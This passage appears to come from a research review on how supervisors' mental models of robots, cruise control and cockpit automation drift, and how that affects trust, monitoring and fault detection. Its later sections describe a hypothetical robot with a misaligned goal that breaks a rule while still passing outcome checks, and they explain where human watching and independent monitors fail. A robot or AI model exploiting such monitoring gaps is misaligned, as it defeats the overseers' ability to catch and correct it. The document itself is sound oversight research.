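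However, a trusting supervisor may assume that the robot knows better than she does. The catch-all combines two beliefs, neither of which helps her predict the robot's route: that it is broken, and that it has good reasons she doesn't know about. The result of the trip can help her judge which is true. Suppose she finds them equally likely after seeing the shortcut, and expects a broken robot to deliver the coffee 30% of the time and a well-informed one 95% of the time. If the coffee arrives, the probability that the robot is well informed rises to 76%, and after a second delivery to 91%. She now trusts the robot almost as much as she did before and has no reason to watch it more, but she still can't predict what it will do next.

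The betting results of Violette and colleagues fit this reply. Before each video, participants chose whether to bet $2 on the robot or on a coin toss, and rated their confidence in the choice. The researchers combined the two into a score from −5 (certain of the coin) to 5 (certain of the robot). The score fell by 3.4 points on average after the robot failed to grip the bottle and by 2.5 after it froze, but rose by 0.2 after the thermos video. When the robot failed and then completed the task in the same video, the score afterward did not differ significantly from the score after an immediate success.

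An odd route followed by a cup of coffee is most like this last case. Trust also recovered without any explanation. After two more successes, 95% of all participants bet on the robot with at least moderate confidence. The first impression still had some effect, as people who had first seen a failure with no recovery ended with an average score of 3.9, against 4.6 for the others. But the bets measure only whether someone expects the robot to succeed.

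People may also blame themselves for what they don't understand. *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task* (Barnard, Galvez Trigo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 42 participants instructed a "trainee robot", played by a human actor, to sort clothes into baskets. When the actor made deliberate errors, some participants apologized or doubted that they had given the right instructions. They may just have been polite because the robot was played by a person, but if people give a trainee the benefit of the doubt, they will probably give more to a robot with a good record.

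*Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* found something similar in a repeated game with unexpectedly small rewards. The more a participant credited the robot with the ability to plan and act, the less they saw it as the cause of the bad result. This correlation doesn't show that crediting the robot with these abilities led people to excuse it.

The objection is strongest when the robot fails at its task. As long as a robot mostly succeeds, the experiments suggest that a surprise does little lasting damage to trust, so it probably won't make a supervisor watch the robot much more either. But none of them followed a supervisor who had trusted a robot for months. To find out whether such a supervisor attributes unexplained actions to a mechanical cause or a mental one, a researcher could borrow the method of *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid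 Robots?*, in which participants looked at a series of pictures of a robot and moved a slider between a mechanical explanation, such as a malfunction, and a mental one.

### Fading surprise

Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior*, put a formula to the intuition that surprise fades when people see the same oddity again. At each step after the first there is a probability of $1 - \gamma$ that the person ignores the oddity from then on, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If $IE$ is the inexplicability of the robot's plan (the distance-based score without its minus sign), then the total over $T$ tasks is

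$$IE \times (1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}) = IE \times \frac{1 - \gamma^T}{1 - \gamma}$$

With γ at 0.9, ten unexpected trips count for as much as 6.5 first sightings, and no number of trips counts for more than ten first sightings. But the coffee robot uses 6 extra units every time it takes the long route that people expect, and that total grows without limit, reaching 60 after ten trips and 600 after a hundred. A robot that weighs surprise against these extra units therefore has less and less reason to meet expectations the longer it works with the same person.

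Kulkarni and colleagues did not test the discount on people. Their formula is also broader than the intuition behind it, because it discounts surprise by the number of tasks so far, whatever the robot did in them. By the tenth task, an oddity counts for only 39% of its full value, even if the person has never seen it before. If people got used to surprises in general, they would miss new kinds of fault too, but if they get used only to the shortcut, a trip to the storeroom should still surprise them.

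The formula also doesn't explain why surprise fades. Sreedharan and colleagues suggested in 2021 that it fades partly because people form a new hypothesis that explains the behavior. The coffee example shows how one might tell whether a supervisor has done so. If she has only her map and the catch-all, the probability she gives the shortcut rises from 0.002 before the first sighting to 0.011 before the second. If she has also thought of the open passage, it rises from 0.011 to 0.74. Surprise fades in both cases, but it nearly disappears at once when she has an explanation that fits, although that pattern alone can't show that the explanation is true.

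Barnard and colleagues saw reactions to errors weaken in their laundry experiment. One participant laughed, smiled and leaned toward the "robot" at its first error, but only smiled and said "ok" at its fourth. The researchers thought this might be acceptance or resignation. Some participants also learned to anticipate errors, and one said "No, not that one" before the item had reached the wrong basket. Weaker reactions and better predictions can evidently occur in the same task.

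In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) put a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and programmed it to make occasional errors, such as failing to put a cup under the machine. The 49 people who used it reacted to its errors, and sometimes to the absence of an error. They had probably come to expect one, which they could have learned only by watching, because the robot explained nothing. Only seven came back for another visit, so the study provides little evidence about months of use.

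### Changing the building instead

Kulkarni and colleagues propose another way to deal with surprise: changing the surroundings until the robot's best plan is also the one people expect. In their example, customers expect a robot waiter to go between two tables, but it can't fit through the gap and has to go around. If the owner puts up barriers at the gap, customers will expect the robot to go around.

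The owner pays for the barriers once, while the robot's odd route would surprise customers on every visit. In a simulation with six possible barriers, the planning software added none when the robot served each customer only once, but added some when it served each customer up to ten times. A longer relationship doesn't always favor a redesign, though. In a delivery problem where the changes forced the robot to take extra steps, the software chose no changes across fifty tasks because the extra steps kept adding up while the surprise leveled off.

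The researchers also tested the method on 60 simulated problems from three standard planning domains. For a single round of tasks, the changes reduced inexplicability by an average of 85%, 59% and 29% in the three domains. The cost of the robot's plans rose by about 10% in the first domain and 8% in the third. It did not rise in the second, because the change there could consist of telling people that the robot can't move diagonally in certain places, which amounts to a single explanation given in advance.

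The method requires the designer to know what people expect, and Kulkarni and colleagues assume the designer does. It also corrects people's predictions only where someone has changed the surroundings. A customer who sees the barriers will expect the robot to go around these two tables, but may still believe it can squeeze between any others.

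## What long-term studies of users have measured

Drift takes weeks or months, so the best evidence would come from asking the same people about the same machine repeatedly. Few researchers have done this. Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025) knew of no earlier study that had followed people's understanding of a robot at work outside the laboratory, so they ran one, *Dynamics of Mental Models*, in a rehabilitation unit with mostly elderly patients. Most of the other evidence comes from longer-running research on partly self-driving cars.

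### A robot that patrols a ward

For five weeks the robot drove from room to room, day and night, looking for patients who had fallen, patients standing up alone, and closed doors that should have been open. When it found a problem, it sent an alert and a picture to the staff's phones, and a staff member pressed a button to take charge and went to look. An "explain me more" button showed a short explanation of the alert. Otherwise the robot displayed only its status, such as patrolling or low battery.

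Thirty-one nurses and nursing assistants took part. They answered the same questionnaire before a hands-on tutorial, right after it, and then once a week. The questionnaire had six questions about the robot, each with five possible answers, and participants also rated from 1 to 7 how sure they were of each answer. The share of correct answers measured objective understanding, and the ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, measured subjective understanding. Because of holidays and changing shifts, only about 15 people answered in a typical round, and the researchers collected 105 questionnaires in all.

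The researchers then sorted the questions by whether a participant had any way to learn the answer. Someone who works alongside the robot can see what it does after it finds a closed door, but not how it recognizes that a patient is standing. The robot might rely on body heat, straight legs or shoulder height, and she could learn this only by asking for an explanation.

| Comparison | Learnable, subjective | Learnable, objective | Unlearnable, subjective | Unlearnable, objective |
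|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after the tutorial (19 people) | 0.14, 0.53 | 0.13, 0.42 | 0.16, 0.41 | 0.24, 0.30 |
| Up to one week of work and at least a month | 0.36, 0.58 | 0.30, 0.37 | 0.27, 0.45 | 0.20, 0.17 |
| Correlation with hours logged in to the app | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.40 |

The tutorial significantly raised every score except objective understanding of the topics it left out. There were no significant differences between newcomers and people who had worked for a month. All the correlations with time in the app were significant except the one of 0.10.

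Staff who had used the app for longer thought they understood the robot better, even for features they had no way of learning about. Their answers were barely more accurate than other people's on the features they could learn about, and less accurate on the rest. Gebellí and colleagues had predicted that accuracy on the unlearnable features would not improve, but not that it might fall. They suggest that it fell because the robot works counterintuitively and nothing corrected the participants' guesses.

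Participants also reported how they knew each answer. Over the weeks, they began to cite "using the robot" for answers they had earlier attributed to the tutorial. "I guess it" remained common even when they rated their understanding in the middle of the scale. The researchers think people who get comfortable with a system may become more confident about all of it, including the parts they have only imagined.

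Explaining only part of a system can also produce this gap. On topics the tutorial left out, participants' confidence rose from 0.16 to 0.41 in a single session, while their accuracy did not change significantly. The tutorial apparently made them feel that they understood what it hadn't covered.

### How much the hospital study shows

The correlation of −0.40 is this study's most direct sign that accuracy can fall while a robot works without explaining itself, but there are several reasons not to rely on it heavily.

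The correlations rest on 67 questionnaires from at most 31 people, many of whom answered several times. The usual significance test treats every questionnaire as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. As a rough check, a correlation of −0.40 among 31 independent people would have a p-value of about 0.03, so it would probably survive. The rise in confidence on unlearnable features would not, because a correlation of 0.30 among 31 people has a p-value of about 0.10. (Even with 67 independent points it would be about 0.014, not the 0.004 that the paper prints.)

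A correlation with hours of use also doesn't establish a fall over time, because people who used the app a lot may have differed from the others to begin with. The comparison by weeks worked comes closer to measuring change. Accuracy on unlearnable features was 0.20 for newcomers and 0.17 for people who had worked with the robot for at least a month, a difference that could easily be chance. Gebellí and colleagues suggest that using the system may affect people more than sharing a building with it.

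It also matters which questions the staff got wrong. Once the robot was running, the unlearnable category consisted mainly of two questions, about how the robot detects standing people and how it detects closed doors. These questions don't test how well a nurse predicts the robot, because she can be wrong about its sensors and still know exactly when her phone will vibrate.

The sorting of questions could have produced some of the correlation. If a participant asked for the explanation that covered one of these questions, that question moved to the learnable category for her, and heavy users had more chances to ask. If the people who asked were also the ones who would have guessed well, heavy users' scores on unlearnable questions would look worse even if nobody's accuracy had fallen.

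Newcomers scored about 0.20 on these questions, no better than guessing, so they had almost nothing to forget. If their accuracy did fall with use, it was because they settled on wrong answers. That is closer to the supervisor who decides that her robot can push obstacles aside than to one who forgets that a passage is open.

Every participant worked with the same robot under the same conditions, and the researchers did not measure trust. The study therefore cannot show whether fuller explanations would have prevented a decline, or whether the staff who trusted the robot most learned the least about it. It provides good evidence that confidence can rise when accuracy does not, as happened in places, but much weaker evidence that the lack of explanation made anyone's mental model worse.

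### Limitations that drivers forget

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a chosen speed and slows it to stay a safe distance behind the car in front. Its sensors may miss some vehicles, such as a stopped car or a motorcycle near the edge of the lane. A driver who has read the manual knows this but may drive for weeks without seeing it happen.

In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015) studied 15 drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control (ACC). The drivers read the relevant parts of the manual and then drove the same route ten times within two months. Their trust rose quickly, leveled off after the fifth drive (about 3.5 hours of driving) and stayed high. Meanwhile, the limitations they had read about but never encountered tended to disappear from their mental models.

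This is a clearer case of forgetting than anything observed in the hospital. The car did not change, the drivers had started with correct information, and their trust did not reflect the loss. But they forgot only part of what they knew, and a driver can forget a few rare limitations while getting better at predicting the car in ordinary traffic. The study also had no group that received reminders, so it can't show how much reminders would have helped.

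Beggiato and Krems (2013) had already found the same fading in a driving simulator. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, a doctoral dissertation that covers both studies, reports that the researchers divided 51 drivers into three groups and gave each a different description of the same cruise control. One description was correct, one left out the problems that did occur, and one added problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of highway three times within six weeks.

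The three groups' mental models converged toward that of the correctly informed group. Drivers who had not been told about the problems learned of them by experiencing them, but their trust fell steadily and did not recover. Drivers who had expected extra problems gradually stopped expecting them, and their trust grew.

Forgetting made this last group's model more accurate, since the problems they forgot did not exist. Drivers on the road forgot real limitations, so the same process made their models less accurate. A driver can't easily tell which situation she is in, because in both someone has warned her about something that hasn't happened.

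A driver has some reason to doubt a warning that never comes true. Suppose she is 90% sure that her car has a certain limitation, which, if real, would show up on 30% of drives. After ten drives without it, Bayes' rule lowers her confidence to about 20%. If it would show up on only 1% of drives, she should still be 89% sure. If it could never show up on her usual route, she learns nothing about it from driving there. So reasonable inference can explain why drivers stop believing in a common limitation that doesn't appear, but not why they would stop believing in a rare one after ten trips along the same road.

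The simulator study also measured drivers' behavior by recording how often they completed a visual task while driving, on the assumption that people who expect trouble watch the road instead. Correctly informed drivers did less of the task when a risky situation came up. Drivers who had been told nothing cut back only after the first surprise. Those who expected problems that never came were already less watchful in the corresponding situations on the second drive. If the same holds for supervisors, one who forgets a robot's limitation would monitor the robot less in the situations where that limitation matters.

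Parts of a mental model may fade in much less than two months. In *Mental Model Evolvement During Drivers' First Experience with Conditionally Automated Driving Systems*, Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth (2025) studied 29 people new to Drive Pilot, which can take over the driving under certain conditions. The participants answered a questionnaire before learning anything about the system, after a short instructional video, and after a drive on a German motorway. Their beliefs about the system became more accurate at each step, but their mental models were less complete after the drive than after the video, especially regarding limitations they had not encountered.

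Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth measured accuracy and completeness separately, since a single score would have hidden the loss. If a test asks mostly about everyday situations, drivers' scores will rise even as they forget the rare ones. The accuracy $A(t)$ of a supervisor's predictions has the same weakness, because it depends on which questions the tester chooses.

### Six months with a new car

Owners who learn from their own cars don't always follow this pattern. *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models* (Carney, Gaspar and colleagues, 2022) followed 39 people who had just bought their first car with adaptive cruise control, testing them six times over about six months with 20 true-or-false statements and three traffic scenarios. Scores improved, mostly because the owners understood the system's limitations better. *Reaction to a critical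 situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) also reports that drivers' mental models became more accurate after experience.

These results conflict with the forgetting studies less than they seem to. The new owners didn't have to study the manual first, so they had less to forget and more to learn by driving. They also drove wherever they liked for half a year, which gave them more chances to encounter a limitation than ten trips along one route would. The tests may have helped too, since 15 of the 23 questions were about limitations and the owners saw them six times. The researchers also asked the owners every week whether anything the car did had confused them and whether they had tried to find out why, a regular prompt that few supervisors get.

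The average also combines groups with different results. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Fact Sheet Longer Term Exposure and Drivers Mental Models of ADAS Technology* (2022), drivers with high knowledge improved between the first and last session, over six months of driving. Those with low knowledge did not, and some of them ended with a poorer understanding than they had at the start.

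It is unclear how well the questionnaire scores reflect driving behavior. At the end of the study, participants drove in a simulator where the cruise control met situations it couldn't handle, and their scores did not predict how they responded. Nine of the 39 participants missed this drive because of the pandemic, so the sample may have been too small to show a relationship.

### First models that persist

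Some research suggests that people's mental models neither improve nor worsen much over time. In *How it Works*, Tullio, Dey and colleagues (2007) interviewed eight office workers over six weeks about a system that predicted whether their managers could be interrupted. The workers often found ways to fit contrary evidence into their existing idea of how the system worked.

Gebellí and colleagues cite this study and Kulesza and colleagues' (2012) recommender-system experiment, *Tell Me More?*, as evidence that people tend to keep their initial beliefs. They add that the information people received in both studies was probably too short and basic to change much. In the recommender experiment, however, people who received extra explanation did understand the system better.

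If supervisors' first mental models of a robot persist, its unexplained actions may do less harm than the drift hypothesis predicts. When a supervisor explains away whatever contradicts her mistaken model, the model doesn't drift, but watching the robot more might not correct it either.

The drivers in the simulator did give up their wrong models within three drives, probably because they could see cruise control fail. A driver whose car doesn't slow down for something ahead can't easily keep believing that it always will. By contrast, an office worker who wrongly predicts what a busy manager will do can't see which of many possible causes is responsible.

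### People who improved with practice

The most encouraging results come from a much shorter study. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) asked 45 people to work through 16 passages with a system that translates spoken French into written English. For each passage, participants could listen to the French and read the translation, then accept a sentence or have it replaced by a professional translation. A separate program used the resulting text to answer a question.

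The scoring rewarded people for knowing where the system fails. A correct answer earned up to 12 points, and the reward shrank with every sentence replaced. A participant who missed an error that led the program to a wrong answer lost 6 points. In a four-sentence passage with one serious error, replacing only the faulty sentence earns 9 points, the best possible result. Replacing that sentence and one other earns 6, and accepting everything loses 6. The researchers call the gap between a score and the best possible score "simple regret", which is 0, 3 and 15 points for these three choices.

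Over the 16 passages, participants as a whole earned more, got more answers right and came closer to the best result. They were quickest to learn that an incomplete or unnatural sentence was a warning sign. They had more trouble noticing that the system did worse on sports than on science, a pattern that doesn't show in any single sentence.

Unlike the others, participants who knew only basic French did not improve. Their rewards fell slightly over time and their regret grew, because they replaced more and more sentences to be safe. They received the same feedback as everyone else, but a participant who can't follow the French learns from a wrong answer only that something was wrong with the translation. Similarly, a supervisor whose robot fails to bring coffee learns only that something went wrong on the way.

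Han and colleagues also showed one group a written transcript of the French and another group a translation with likely errors highlighted. Participants with highlights got the most answers right (70%, against 65% with no help) but had the lowest average score, because they tended to replace whatever the system marked. Those with transcripts had the highest average score. These comparisons are tentative, because each group had only 15 people and fluent speakers scored lower with either kind of help, but they suggest that help can improve people's decisions without teaching them much about where the machine fails.

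### What the users could check

The translation study took less than an hour, so it shows how people build a mental model but not whether they keep it. It also differs from the hospital study in many other ways. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) point out in their workshop proposal, *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, that researchers elicit mental models by such different methods that their results are hard to compare. A score based on points earned may not rise and fall with one based on multiple-choice answers.

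Even so, feedback explains much of the difference. The translation users learned after every passage whether they had judged the system correctly, and most could connect a bad result with something they had heard or read. The hospital staff found out whether an alarm was real when they walked into the room, but not how the robot had decided to raise it. The cruise control drivers got excellent feedback about the limitations they encountered but none about the others. In each case, people had the most trouble with what they couldn't check. The comparison between fluent and basic French speakers supports this best because they all did the same task under the same rules, though the two groups may differ in more than their French.

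The earlier illustration, in which the outdated share of beliefs settled at $c/(c + \omega r)$, can describe this if $c$ now stands for forgetting. Watching never corrects a belief about a limitation that never appears in the robot's behavior, so $r$ is zero and the formula gives 1 at any monitoring rate. Even a supervisor who watches every task will eventually lose such beliefs unless something other than the robot's behavior reminds her of them.

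So a supervisor who watches the coffee robot's usual run will probably keep an accurate picture of that run. She is more likely to forget what she was told about rare situations, such as what the robot does when it meets a locked door or a wet floor.

None of these studies spent several months comparing a trusted machine that explains itself with the same machine without explanations. None of them changed the machine partway through either, so they can show forgetting and wrong inference but not how long people keep believing something that is no longer true. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) calls for long-term evaluations that include changes in what a car can do and test whether drivers recognize its new limits. It also recommends recording software versions so that researchers can trace a decline in drivers' readiness to the change that caused it.

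## Recognizing errors and misaligned behavior with an inaccurate model

Forgetting that cruise control can miss a stopped car does no harm until the driver comes up behind one. Even then she can brake in time, as long as she is watching the road and realizes that the car isn't going to slow down. A supervisor who wants to catch a robot's fault as it happens likewise has to be watching and has to recognize what she sees:

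$$P(\text{catch}) = \omega \times d$$

Here ω is the monitoring rate and $d$ is the probability that the supervisor recognizes a fault she is watching. Drift in her mental model can mostly lower $d$. Complacency, or watching a machine too little because one assumes it is working, mostly lowers ω.

At a monitoring rate of 0.233, one of the rates Zahedi, Verma and colleagues estimated, a supervisor with a perfect model ($d = 1$) catches 23.3% of faults. If she recognizes only half of the faults she watches, she catches about 12%. A supervisor who watches 72.1% of tasks could overlook two-thirds of the faults she watches and still catch as many as the supervisor with the perfect model. When people watch a trusted robot as little as the first supervisor does, they miss more faults because they aren't watching than they could miss because their model has drifted.

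The comparison changes if the same fault keeps happening. Suppose the robot cuts through a sterile laboratory on every coffee run. A supervisor who watches 23.3% of tasks has a 93% chance of watching at least one of the next ten runs. If she knows the laboratory is off limits, her inattention only delays the discovery. If she wrongly believes the robot may go there, she won't recognize the fault however many runs she watches.

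The formula also assumes that she picks tasks to watch at random. A supervisor who knows which tasks the robot tends to fail can be watching during more of the faults. If a tenth of the tasks produce half of the faults, and she watches all of those tasks and spends the rest of her watching time on the others, she will be watching during 57% of faults at the same overall rate of 0.233. An accurate model can therefore raise the first factor as well as the second. A robot that takes unexpected routes only after its supervisor trusts it lowers the first factor, because those routes come when she is watching least.

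### Evidence about watching

The best-known experiments on complacency used a simple flight simulation. Participants kept a target centered with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks, while software monitored four gauges and corrected malfunctions. The software missed some malfunctions, which participants had to catch themselves.

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested 24 people working with software that caught some malfunctions and missed others. Each person completed twelve ten-minute blocks, with 16 malfunctions per block. For half of the participants, the software caught the same number in every block, either 14 or 9. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and 9. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but in every later block the people whose software alternated caught significantly more of the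 malfunctions it missed. After the fourth block they were catching over 80% of these, while the other group's detection rate stayed low.

In the last two blocks, the software stopped detecting anything. The steady group improved but still did worse than the other group. Surprisingly, people whose software always missed 7 malfunctions in 16 did no better than those whose software always missed 2. The software's consistency, rather than its accuracy, seems to have made people less watchful.

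In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) report two experiments with 40 people in which the same pattern emerged after about 20 minutes. The two publications probably share participants, so they don't count as independent confirmations. Parasuraman and colleagues also found that when people had only the gauges to watch, they caught the software's misses very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied.

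Participants evidently knew what a malfunction looked like and could spot one when they had nothing else to do. These experiments therefore nearly separate the effect of attention from that of model accuracy, but people with erratic software had better reason to believe that it needed watching. The coffee supervisor is in a similar position to the group that did worst, since she has pictures to label and a robot that performs the same way every day.

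Airline pilots also report skipping checks when nothing prompts them. In a survey of 276 pilots at a US airline (Flight Safety Foundation, 2010), 62% said that at least 86% of the time, they check that the navigation mode is engaged after reprogramming a route. Only 20% said they check the automation's mode that often after an interruption such as a restroom break, and 38% said they do so at most 45% of the time. These are the pilots' own estimates and may be inaccurate.

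### When normal behavior looks strange

A supervisor who watches every task still has to decide which surprises to act on. Suppose she watches 1,000 tasks, 10 of which involve a fault, and 9 of the faults surprise her. Her model of the robot is accurate enough that only 2% of the 990 normal tasks, about 20, also surprise her. She is surprised about 29 times, and about 31% of those surprises are faults.

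Now suppose that the robot has started taking shortcuts without explaining them, and 20% of normal tasks surprise her. That makes 198 surprises from normal tasks and still only 9 from faults. If $f$ is the share of normal tasks that look surprising, then

$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{surprise}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + f \times 0.99}$$

which is 0.31 when $f$ is 0.02 and 0.04 when $f$ is 0.20. Faults surprise her as often as before, but a surprise is now weak evidence of a fault.

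If she stops the robot whenever it surprises her, she makes 22 needless stops for every fault she catches, compared with about 2 before. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the costs. Let $p$ be the probability that a surprise is a fault, $c$ the cost of a needless stop and $L$ the loss that stopping a fault prevents. She should stop the robot when

$$p\,L > (1 - p)\,c$$

A supervisor with the accurate model should act on a surprise if a fault is more than about 2.2 times as harmful as a needless stop. With the inaccurate model, the threshold is 22 times. If a fault is ten times as harmful, the supervisor with the accurate model should act on every surprise and will catch 9 of the 10 faults. The one with the inaccurate model should ignore them all and will catch none, even though her choice is sensible given the information she has.

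That result assumes she treats all surprises alike. She could instead raise her threshold and stop the robot only for the strongest ones. Suppose the strength of her surprise follows a bell curve for normal tasks and another of the same width, centered higher, for faults. If she raised her threshold enough to cut needless stops from 198 back to 20, she would catch only about 5 of the 10 faults.

Some of the 198 surprises may share a cause, however. If 150 of them come from one open passage, learning about it once, from an explanation or a good guess, would leave her with 48 needless surprises. Faults would then cause 16% of her surprises. Getting used to repeated behavior also reduces needless stops, but it helps only if she still notices new faults.

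An inaccurate model can also make faults look normal. A supervisor who thinks the robot can push obstacles aside will not be surprised to see it drive toward a solid one, so her $d$ falls even if she never raises a false alarm.

### Pilots who looked and did not see

Pilots provide some of the best evidence on how people recognize automation errors, because a modern airliner often acts without an immediate command. Its flight management system follows a route that the pilots enter, using different modes for tasks such as holding an altitude or descending. It can also change modes by itself, such as when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or leaves its safe speed range.

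In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) asked Boeing 737-300 pilots to describe occasions when the system had surprised them, and 135 replied. They reported 28 mode changes that nobody had commanded. In another case, air traffic control had told a crew to level off at about 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew had not updated the cruise altitude in the computer. The aircraft then flew past the point where it should have started down. When the pilots had worked out why and began the descent, the computer took the plane down at 6,000 feet per minute to return to the planned path, which set off an air traffic control alert. The computer had worked as designed, but the crew had not realized that the old altitude entry would delay the descent.

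Sarter and Woods then put 20 pilots through an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown aircraft with this kind of automation, for about 1,000 hours on average, and the other six were finishing their training. Just before takeoff, the researchers asked how they would abort the takeoff at 40 knots. At that speed, the automatic throttle will push the levers forward again unless the pilot disconnects it. Sixteen of the 20 left out this step. Of the four who included it, one did not know what would happen without it.

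Later in the flight, the researchers switched off the simulated glideslope, a radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The glideslope indicator and the guidance bars disappeared from the pilots' display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice anything had changed, although they were looking directly at the display.

The pilots were watching during those minutes and still missed the fault. The experiment therefore shows that people can look without recognizing a fault, but it doesn't show that an inaccurate mental model caused the delay. Sarter and Woods also blame the display, which signaled the failure only by removing something. They did not time detection or compare pilots who understood the system well with pilots who didn't.

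The pilots were often unaware of the gaps in their knowledge. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said afterward. Sarter and Woods suggest that pilots get by with a few familiar methods, so they rarely run into what they don't understand. Having the knowledge was not always enough, either. Three pilots knew how the automatic throttle behaves during takeoff but could not apply this to aborting one. Measuring a supervisor's model with questions alone could therefore overestimate how many faults she would recognize.

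Recovering from a problem doesn't always require understanding it. In *Beyond Automation Surprises*, Nikolic and Sarter (2005) studied how pilots in a simulator dealt with disturbances to their flight path. The design of the cockpit's feedback delayed pilots in detecting the disturbances, and they seldom diagnosed the cause because they lacked both knowledge and time. Overall, they still completed the flight successfully.

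### Teaching people how the machine works

If people miss faults because they don't know enough about a machine, teaching them about it should help them catch more. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants. Each wrote a cover letter with an assistant that offered up to five suggestions at a time. The researchers set it to put a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions.

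Half of the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The others watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it generated its suggestions, and afterward they did better on questions about how it worked. This second group accepted more faulty suggestions per word and produced letters with more errors, although Rismani and colleagues had expected it to catch more of the mistakes. The difference in letter errors was moderate (0.67 standard deviations). In an earlier pilot with eight people, by contrast, 11% of the suggestions accepted after the fuller explanation contained mistakes, compared with 22% without it.

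Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the system may have made people trust it too much. They also suggest that the better-informed group may have paid more attention to the content of suggestions than to their spelling. The finding is tentative. The groups did not differ significantly in the proportion of accepted suggestions that contained mistakes (p = 0.084). The better-informed group also had fewer native English speakers (42% against 67%), although the researchers found no evidence in a further analysis that this explained the result.

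Unlike the pilot and gauge studies, this one randomly assigned people to learn more or less about how the machine worked. But nothing in the longer video would have helped anyone predict which suggestions contained mistakes, and people recognize a misspelled word by knowing English, whatever they believe about the software. The video improved $M_h^R$ in a respect that didn't matter for the faults, which people caught using $M_h^*$. The researchers recorded what people accepted and edited but not how carefully they read, so the experiment can't separate the effect of model accuracy from that of attention either.

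A better mental model need not come from a longer explanation. Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* says that pilots must know how the system interacts with its environment but can do without the engineering details. Similarly, the coffee supervisor needs to know when the robot takes which route, rather than how its route planner works. An experiment that varied this kind of knowledge and tracked where people looked would test the drift hypothesis much more directly.

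### Errors and misalignment

In all of these studies, the machine made errors or confused its users. None of the machines pursued a goal that its users would have rejected, and that kind of fault can be much harder to catch.

An error usually spoils the result. If a robot is sent to fetch coffee and its map wrongly shows a blocked passage as open, it gets stuck, and the supervisor notices that the coffee has not arrived.

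A robot whose only goal is to deliver coffee quickly might carry it through a sterile laboratory. The coffee arrives early, so the supervisor trusts the robot a little more. If contaminated samples turn up weeks later, nobody has an obvious reason to suspect the robot. Checking the coffee can't reveal this fault, so someone has to know which route the robot took.

Misalignment is more likely than an error to leave the result intact, because a robot that pursues a slightly wrong goal can still be good at the part of the job that people check. But a robot with a faulty map may go through the laboratory by mistake and still deliver the coffee, and one with the wrong goal may fail to deliver it at all.

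If the supervisor sees the robot enter the laboratory, she can tell from her task model alone that it shouldn't be there. An accurate model of the robot helps her predict that it will go in, so that she can stop it before it does. It also helps her work out why the robot went in, which determines how she should respond.

Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that the robot's map fails to mark the laboratory as off limits and a 10% chance that the robot gives the rule no weight. She corrects the map. A robot that was only mistaken would now enter the laboratory on perhaps 2% of trips, while one that ignores the rule would do so on 70%. If the robot goes in on the next trip she watches, then

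$$P(\text{ignores the rule}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.7}{0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9 \times 0.02} \approx 0.80$$

She can draw this conclusion only because she knows what each kind of robot would do after the correction. If she thought both were equally likely to go in, the probability would stay at 10% and she might just correct the map again.

A trusting supervisor may also revise her task model, $M_h^*$, to fit what she sees. She rightly accepted that the passage was open, and when the robot crosses the laboratory, she may likewise conclude that somebody has given it permission. Both routes are unexpected and fast, and the robot delivers the coffee either way, so after months of harmless shortcuts she can come to accept the forbidden one too. Predicting the robot more accurately would not correct this error, because the error is in $M_h^*$.

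### Outcome checks and independent monitors

For many errors, a supervisor doesn't need an accurate model of the robot if she can check its results and leave the rest to an independent monitor. Suppose 7 of every 10 faults spoil the result, and checking results catches those 7. If she also watches 23.3% of tasks and recognizes 90% of the faults she sees, she catches about 0.6 of the other 3. If drift reduced her recognition to 30%, she would catch about 0.2, and the total would fall only from 7.6 to 7.2.

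The objection is weaker if the three hidden faults are the most serious ones. Checking outcomes also catches some faults too late, even when they do show in the outcome. For example, a pilot aborting a takeoff can't wait to see whether the aircraft stops on the runway.

An independent monitor can cover part of this gap. A program that compares the robot's position with a list of forbidden rooms can check every trip, even when a person would get bored, and it doesn't need a model of how the robot makes decisions. But it works only if someone put the laboratory on the list, and writing a good list requires anticipating what the robot might do. The monitor's designer, rather than the supervisor, then needs an accurate model of the robot. The monitor also needs its own source of information, because if it uses the robot's map, it will repeat the map's mistakes.

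Monitors can also make supervisors less watchful. The participants in the flight simulation were backing up an automatic monitor, and they missed more of its failures when it performed steadily. Suppose a monitor catches 87.5% of faults, as the better software did. A supervisor who catches 80% of the rest leaves 2.5% of all faults undetected, while one who catches only 20% leaves 10% undetected.

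Rismani and colleagues recommend that writing assistants show the quality of a suggestion or prompt the user to reflect, rather than explain more about how the system works. Such prompts could raise $d$ directly, but they could also lead people to follow the prompt and stop judging for themselves, as Han and colleagues' participants tended to do when they replaced whatever the translation system highlighted.

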